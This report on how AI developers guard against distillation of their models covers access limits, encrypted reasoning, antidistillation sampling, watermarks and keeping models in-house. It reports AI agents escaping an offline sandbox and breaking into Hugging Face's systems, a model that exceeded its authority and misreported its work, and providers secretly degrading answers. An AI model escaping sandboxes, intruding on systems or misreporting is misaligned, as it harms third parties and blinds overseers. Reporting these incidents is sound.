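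A messy version of this test took place in autumn 2026. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Business Times, quotes an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. The rule can explain little of the delay before that date, but it will make any later delay hard to interpret.

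Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and claims a new design lets it match models about three times its size. If that claim is true, the company was still improving its models despite the safeguards. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects safeguards to slow updates to existing models first, and expects limits on computing power to have more effect on training new flagship models.

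GSMinfo reports that when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to distil, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's. If that is true, one provider's safeguards may only lead a rival to switch to another provider with a comparable model. A monopolist's safeguards could have a larger effect, because the rival would have no comparable model to switch to.

### The policy response by December 2026

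Congress had still not passed a law against distillation in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged it to adopt H.R. 8283, a bill aimed at the theft of AI models. A bill introduced on 22 October would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Another bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

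Chip restrictions have moved faster. The November rule requires licences for large amounts of computing power, and some data centres that already serve Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties want to add further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A rival can still collect a model's answers under such measures, but they limit what it can do with them.

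US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips.

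Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week over the new chip restrictions. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

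## Measures that make AI outputs harder to learn from

While Congress debated distillation, the American developers were already changing their services. A provider can limit who gets access to a model, hide the model's reasoning, alter its answers, or look for signs of copying in customers' traffic and in rival models.

### Limiting access

The American agencies behind the September 2026 advisory want providers to check customers' identities more carefully, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. These checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, but they don't stop resellers, and neither does Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China.

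A provider can also reserve its strongest model for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with the same weights. At their release in June 2026, only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, the equivalent of a weapon's export variant. Fable 5 has classifiers that check requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology and can divert matching requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

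There is some evidence that this works. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that the cybersecurity safeguard foiled a rival's attempt to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber skills. But Anthropic protected those answers by withholding them from most of its customers.

### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

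OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell answers with a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. This is a problem in long tasks, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and the customer's software has to send back the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic therefore includes the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software stores and returns but cannot read.

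Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a further rule, added in 2026. Distillers often alter the earlier part of a conversation to try to extract the hidden reasoning. The API now checks that the messages, tools and standing instructions before each thinking block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error by default. Developers can choose to have the block removed instead, and Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning.

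On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Conversations that a distiller has collected therefore become less useful once Anthropic bans the account.

The rule covers all API accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four slightly older models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them.

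These measures also cause problems for honest developers. Many of their programs summarise older messages to shorten a long conversation, or change the available tools during a task. Developers have to either adapt these programs or let Claude lose some of its reasoning, which can make it use many more tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for both functions, but they are still in beta.

### Antidistillation sampling

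Some researchers have tried leaving a model's reasoning visible but making it less useful for training other models. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) steer it towards the choices that would most harm a student model trained on its output.

The provider doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy student. It calculates which change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a set of test problems fastest, and makes a second copy with the weights moved slightly in that direction. For each possible next token *a*, it then computes

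Δ(a) = (ln p_worse(a) − ln p_proxy(a)) / ε

where ε is the size of the change. A positive Δ means that the worsened copy finds the token more likely than the original proxy does. For very small changes, this also measures how much training on that token would harm the proxy. The provider can therefore score the entire vocabulary by running two small models, without training a student on each token to see what happens.

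The teacher chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp(ln p(a) / τ + λΔ(a))

where *p*(*a*) is its usual probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher would normally write "so" 60 percent of the time and "then" 40 percent. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "then", the probabilities become 36 and 64 percent. A nonsensical token with a probability of 0.01 percent would still be very rare even if its λΔ were 2.

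Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher still solved 70 percent of the problems, but the student performed worse after training on its traces than before. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

Even 70 percent accuracy would be poor for honest customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same teacher normally solves about 89 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 70 percent, it would give 30 wrong answers in every hundred instead of about 11.

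Accuracy scores also don't measure all of the harm. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that answer an English question correctly but switch into another language partway through. A customer might be unable to check the reasoning in such a trace. A later method, in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), changes only a few influential parts of a trace so that the rest stays coherent.

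### Rewriting the trace

Ma and colleagues let the teacher finish its trace, then have a second model rewrite it before the customer sees it. The rewrite has to make sense and keep the correct answer.

The researchers used an automatic search to find the best instruction for the rewriting model. A language model proposes several instructions, and the researchers train small proxy students on traces rewritten with each one. An instruction's score is the average drop in the students' accuracy. If one student falls from 60 to 20 percent and another from 50 to 30, the score is 30 points. The language model is then given the scores and proposes new instructions.

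The best instruction left students with less than 20 percent accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The largest reduction in student accuracy was about 61 percent. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That improvement probably would not carry over to a leading developer. The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher, but a developer protecting its best model has no better one to correct it. The developer would also have to pay to run a second model on every trace. The researchers scored only the final answers, so they didn't test whether the altered reasoning would mislead a customer who relied on it.

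### What counts as breaking a defence

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that such measurements mean little unless researchers specify what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by its query budget (how many requests it can make), its data budget (how many different prompts it has) and its interface profile (what it can send to the API and what it gets back).

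In most earlier tests, the attacker asked each question once and trained on whatever it received. Under those conditions, antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by about 20 percent. Libon and colleagues kept the same models and 5,231 problems but let the attacker make more queries, which could shrink the student's accuracy loss to a few percent. Allowing one extra input feature, which some commercial APIs offer, nearly eliminated the loss at every setting that kept the teacher at least 70 percent accurate.

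If a provider makes its answers less reliable, honest customers will have to ask again, so the provider can hardly assume that a copier will ask only once. It also has to repeat its tests whenever it changes its API.

Further training after distillation can undo much of the harm done by mildly altered traces. Javaheri and colleagues trained students further with reinforcement learning, as a serious rival probably would. Students that had learned from mildly altered traces then did almost as well as those that had learned from unaltered ones. Lasting damage required a setting that cut the teacher's own performance by 86 percent. Ma and colleagues tested their rewritten traces only on students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, so those traces might also do less harm after reinforcement learning.

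Providers have nevertheless begun to alter content. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions.

### Recognising a copier or a copy

Providers can rarely tell the purpose of a single request, since a mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof. They can look for coordination between accounts, which Anthropic noticed, and for accounts that never go idle. But Javaheri and colleagues think current systems probably recognise distillation campaigns only in hindsight.

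Providers can also mark the answers so that a student model trained on them acquires the mark. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret association between two phrases into a tenth of the teacher's traces. The provider can later test a suspect model for the association. With 20 questions, they detected the mark in at least 99 percent of trials on each of three student models, and wrongly detected it in unmarked models in at most 2 percent. An older method, which replaces words with synonyms, detected at least 94 percent of students with only five questions, but it also flagged more than three quarters of the unmarked models.

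In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, backdoors hardly passed to student models through text. Ma's watermark does pass to students this way, presumably because their training data contains the secret association itself.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put the mark in the structure of sentences instead of their wording. They train the original model so that its conclusions in one field, such as mathematics, tend to follow certain secret patterns of meaning. To test a suspect model, the owner asks 100 questions in that field and counts the conclusions that match. Sun and colleagues estimated that unmarked models match at most 2.95 percent of the time. To keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand, they set the threshold at

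100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5

which they rounded up to 22. The test identified the marked models under all 57 combinations of model and conditions, with no false alarms. A student passed the threshold even when only 5 percent of its training data came from the marked field.

A mark could support a lawsuit or sanctions, but the provider can find it only after the rival has trained its model. The provider must also be able to query the model, so it cannot test one that the rival keeps in-house. Finding a mark might not prove that the rival used covert accounts, because the rival could have collected AI answers that customers posted online.

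### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The new classifiers in Fable 5 covered both suspected distillation and requests for help with building frontier language models. Such requests are not necessarily attempts at distillation, since a customer who asks for help designing an AI chip may not intend to train a model on the answer. Anthropic said it was concerned that, in handling these requests, Claude might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards.

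Anthropic also treated distillation and frontier development differently at first. When it suspected distillation, it openly switched to another model. For frontier development, it wrote in the original system card that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would secretly make the answer less effective, for example by modifying the customer's prompt. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

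Researchers objected that they could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. The policy writer Dean Ball warned that the practice "could silently damage all sorts of work", as WinBuzzer reported, and Nathan Lambert called it appalling. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a LessWrong commentary, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

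Anthropic apologised. On 11 June, two days after publishing the system card, it announced that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. By default, the API blocks the request and returns the reason. The original system card shows that the distillation safeguard had been visible from the start, although WinBuzzer described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation.

Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around, and that its classifiers might flag more innocent requests while it adjusted them.

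### Official advice to act in secret

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended covert measures against distillers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise that providers can show suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, vary the style of answers, or route requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. Once a provider has confirmed malicious distillation, it can secretly alter the answers. The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to outputs, though this can make a model less accurate.

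If a provider secretly degrades its answers to a suspected distiller, the distiller may train its model on bad data instead of opening another account. But secrecy is dangerous for honest customers if the provider acts on suspicion alone. Suppose 1,000 of the provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of honest accounts. It will flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92 percent of the accounts receiving worse answers will belong to honest customers.

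The agencies say that providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model. This would help keep safety tests reliable, but an engineering company that the provider had wrongly flagged might still base decisions on the weakened answers without knowing that it had grounds to complain.

### Selling the answer without the reasoning

An answer that solves a customer's problem can also teach a student model how to solve it, so protecting the answer can make it less useful. Hiding the model's reasoning seems to avoid this tradeoff, because many customers want only the result.

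Javaheri and colleagues tested how much hiding the reasoning protects a model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Hiding it gave little lasting protection in these tests, because after reinforcement learning, students that had learned from what the summaries and answers revealed did about as well as students that had learned from the full traces. The experiments covered only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters, so the full traces may be more useful to a rival with a much stronger model. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a provider would have to remove useful information to protect itself better. Leaving steps out of a proof, for example, would hinder copiers but also make the proof less useful to mathematicians.

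How much a provider can withhold depends on what the customer is buying. If a company asks which of two bridge designs is cheaper, the provider can answer in a single word and keep the calculations to itself. Even that word has some training value, since reinforcement learning can use correct answers to score attempts, but it doesn't show the student model how to do the calculation. If the company asks for a computer program, the answer has to contain the complete solution. The largest campaigns that Anthropic reported were aimed at agentic coding and tool use, where the product itself reveals much of the work.

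For answers on open sale, these measures mostly make copying slower and more expensive, which still helps a leader that replaces its models often.

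## Using AI only inside the organisation that built it

If a developer uses an AI system only internally, outsiders can't query it, so rivals have no answers to train on and the developer doesn't have to decide how much of each answer to hide. Rivals can still learn from what the organisation announces, publishes, sells or does with the system.

### Knowing that something is possible

Rivals can learn from an announcement that a line of research is worth funding. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less computing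 power for training. But o1 is a less useful example for AI kept inside an organisation, because customers could query it.

Rivals may match a capability without an announcement to prompt them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a model it had no immediate plans to release had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. That was too soon for it to have built its system in response, so the two developers had reached the result in parallel.

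According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's researchers also credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and said that the model thought for hours. A rival could not have learned these details reliably from the solutions, and OpenAI could have kept them secret.

### What 722 mathematical manuscripts reveal

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by another unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to computer science. The model was still not public in late November.

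OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, mostly with one fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family of manuscripts answers one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. Buyers of a computer chip cannot work out the factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, by examining the chip, but OpenAI published something close to a yield for its model.

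The cost is probably the most useful information for a rival, because it suggests that developers with the right model can get such results without a huge budget for each problem. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

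The manuscripts make a small training set. If they average 30 pages of 700 tokens each, they contain about 15 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the estimated size of the largest OpenThoughts set. They also leave out most of what a student model would need to imitate, such as the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and did not publish the prompts.

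A rival could instead use the results as practice problems. About 42 percent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. A rival's model could try to prove the same statements, and Lean could score the attempts for reinforcement learning. The rival would know from the published proofs that the problems can be solved, so it wouldn't waste computing power on impossible ones. But there are only about 160 formalised results, and many are probably too hard for a weaker model, so they would add little to its training.

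Mathematicians have had trouble learning even the mathematics from the model's work. In September the same model had produced a 166-page solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his research, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper is not written for humans". A rival can still train its own model on a proof that people find unreadable, but its engineers are unlikely to work out from the proof how OpenAI trained the model that wrote it.

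Researchers can use a published result without knowing how an AI model produced it. On 26 October OpenAI released what it described as a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. If the disproof is correct, it may help anyone looking for faster algorithms, including OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI handled another result announced that day differently. It claimed that its model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered what to do with it. Withholding the proof prevents rivals from using it. Rivals also learn less from the announcement, because they can't be sure that the model succeeded.

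Other developers were already making progress. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic and Google had reported mathematical advances. Days before the October release, Meta said that mathematicians had solved five open problems with help from its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If one of these companies soon matches OpenAI's model, that will not prove it learned anything from the manuscripts.

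### Products and agents

An organisation can also use its AI to design products and sell them. Suppose a company's in-house model discovers a drug. Competitors can analyse the drug and eventually copy it, but they can't work out from the molecule how the model found it, or use it to find the next one. Copying would reduce the company's profit from that drug but not its lead in AI.

Software reveals more because language models learn from source code. A company that published a million lines of code written by its in-house model would give rivals worked solutions to programming problems. It could reveal less by selling the program only in compiled form, or by running it on its own computers.

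Agents that act on the internet expose their behaviour directly. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The chatbot's operator could have recorded whatever the agent sent.

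In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim of such a break-in can collect a log of the agents' actions, similar to the records of tool use that distillers sought from Claude. But the log covers only what the agents happened to do, and may not include their reasoning. Such logs are too haphazard to replace query access, though a rival could use them to learn what the hidden system can do.

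### GCHQ's secret cryptography

The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept public-key encryption, one of the most important ideas in modern cryptography, secret for more than two decades. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely to a large army was expensive. In 1970 James Ellis at GCHQ showed that, in principle, people did not need to share a secret key. The recipient could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different key secret for decrypting them.

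Ellis did not have a practical method. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one, which relied on a computer being able to multiply two large prime numbers easily but not to recover them easily from the product. Cocks had recently arrived from university, where he had studied number theory, and later recalled that the solution took him about half an hour. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

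Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised essentially the same system as Cocks. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. Outsiders therefore reinvented each part within about two to six years, without a product to examine or an announcement to encourage them.

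GCHQ gained little from secrecy in the meantime. It hardly used the methods, partly because they needed a lot of computing power for the time. MIT patented the system that Cocks had found, and public-key cryptography became a foundation of internet commerce.

Knowing that a solution exists may not be enough to find it. Cocks found one in half an hour, but other people at GCHQ had known about Ellis's proof for three years without finding one. Cocks also had the right training, a form of absorptive capacity that a rival might lack.

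The case is strong evidence that preventing every leak doesn't guarantee a lasting monopoly. But it is weak evidence of how often outsiders rediscover secrets, because historians are much less likely to hear of a secret invention that nobody reinvented. An AI model is also harder to reproduce than an idea that a mathematician can work out on paper, because a rival that has guessed how to train the model still needs the chips to do it.

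### Google's in-house chips

Google gained more from secrecy with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks. It installed the first TPUs in its data centres in 2015 and announced them in May 2016. Its engineers published a detailed description in 2017, and outside customers could rent a later version from February 2018.

Google could profit from TPUs without selling them, because it already had a huge business that could use them. The chips made services such as search and translation cheaper to run. People who used Google Translate could judge the translations but learned almost nothing about the hardware. Even the customers who later rented TPUs sent their programs to Google's data centres, so they never had a chip to examine under a microscope.

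In May 2017, a year after Google revealed the TPU, Nvidia announced a chip with special circuits for the same kind of calculation. Designing an advanced chip usually takes more than a year, so Nvidia had probably started before Google's announcement. Any chip designer could already see from published research that neural networks required enormous numbers of multiplications.

Google kept its TPU chip secret for only about a year after it started using it, then chose to disclose it. The case therefore shows that in-house use can be worthwhile, but not how long Google could have stayed ahead by keeping the chip secret. Today Google sells computing power to Anthropic, invests in it, resells its models and competes with it. Presumably Google thinks the income justifies helping a competitor.

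### What a developer gives up by not selling

Most AI developers don't have an advertising business to pay for their computing. The IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 shows how important sales have become to the company. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
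| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, which arose mainly because investors valued the company more highly.

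Anthropic could survive for some time without customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for computing at the early 2026 rate for about seven years. But Anthropic plans to spend much more. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres. If Anthropic spent the full amount evenly over the decade, its cash would last less than 20 months.

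Both estimates are rough. Some of the agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may end up spending less. A developer with no customers would also need fewer chips, since many chips are used to answer customers' queries.

Nearly all of Anthropic's cash came from investors, who might invest less in a company with no sales. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of an event where it disclosed financial details. AI shares were falling generally, so the disclosure may not explain the whole drop.

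A secretive developer could try to impress investors with results instead. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts might help it before its planned stock-market listing. But publishing results also shows rivals what is possible. The developer could show the results privately to a few investors, but one of them might talk.

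Customers also supply information by using a model for tasks its developer never thought of and complaining when it fails. Outsiders can find faults quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An organisation that kept its proofs to itself might have relied on the faulty ones for much longer.

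### Other sources of money and progress

A government could fund the developer in place of sales revenue, as Britain funded GCHQ, whose cryptographers did not need customers. AI would cost much more. Epoch AI describes the American data-centre boom as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. That comparison covers several companies, so a government backing only one developer could spend less, but it would still need to make AI one of its largest projects.

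A rich parent company with patient shareholders could also pay, as could profits from using the AI in-house, for example to trade shares or discover drugs. Arrow doubted that such use would be very profitable, and he may be right about general-purpose models. The developer of such a model would have to enter dozens of industries to earn what it could get by selling access to companies that already know those industries.

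The most important substitute may be AI that speeds up its developer's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

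In one poll, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

These figures come from OpenAI, which warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures also don't show that the agents could replace outside revenue. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, attributed all its central ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming agent.

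If a developer sells access to its best AI agents, its rivals can use them to write code and run experiments faster, even if they never train on the agents' outputs. If it keeps the agents in-house, only its own research speeds up. This advantage will grow if agents get better at research.

### Illustration: when withholding extends a lead

Suppose a leader's best model improves by 10 points a year on some test if the leader sells nothing, and a follower's improves by 8 points a year without access to the leader's models. The leader's advantage would then grow by 2 points a year.

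If the leader starts selling, it uses the revenue to buy more chips, and its progress rises by 30 percent, to 13 points a year. The follower also speeds up, because it can use the leader's models in its research and train on their answers. If the follower speeds up by 25 percent, it improves by 10 points a year. The lead then grows by 3 points a year, compared with 2 if the leader withholds its models, so selling is better for the lead. If the follower speeds up by 50 percent, it improves by 12 points a year and the lead grows by only 1, so withholding is better.

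The two policies are equally good when the follower gains 37.5 percent and improves by 11 points a year. More generally, if *L* and *F* are the two developers' speeds without sales, and selling raises them by the fractions *s* and *f*, withholding extends the lead when

fF > sL

If a government or parent company supplies most of the money, sales add little to the leader's speed. The fraction *s* is then small, and withholding is better even if access helps the follower only slightly.

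This calculation assumes that the customers the leader turns away spend their money on something other than AI. If they buy from the follower instead, and the extra revenue raises its progress from 8 to 9 points a year, the leader's advantage grows by only 1 point a year when it withholds. Withholding is then better only if access would speed up the follower by more than 50 percent, rather than 37.5 percent. A monopolist with no close competitor loses less by withholding, because its customers have no comparable alternative.

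No one has measured these effects for real developers. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that using leading models could shrink a follower's tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold, but not eliminate it. That could be a large gain, but if most of it comes once, when the follower first gets access, it won't raise the follower's speed every year as the calculation assumes.

### Models that developers held back in 2026

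In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a restricted release rather than internal-only use, since those organisations could query the model. The public got access to a comparable model with safeguards, Fable 5, in June.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withheld it entirely after internal tests in which the model sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

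On 17 November, seven weeks after news of that decision, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra helped OpenAI stay ahead, because the company might have been further ahead if that model had been safe enough to sell.

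Both developers held these models back for safety reasons, not to keep them from rivals. The decisions show that a leading developer can withhold a valuable model for weeks or months despite strong competition. They are weak evidence that a developer could forgo sales altogether, because both companies kept selling other models in the meantime.
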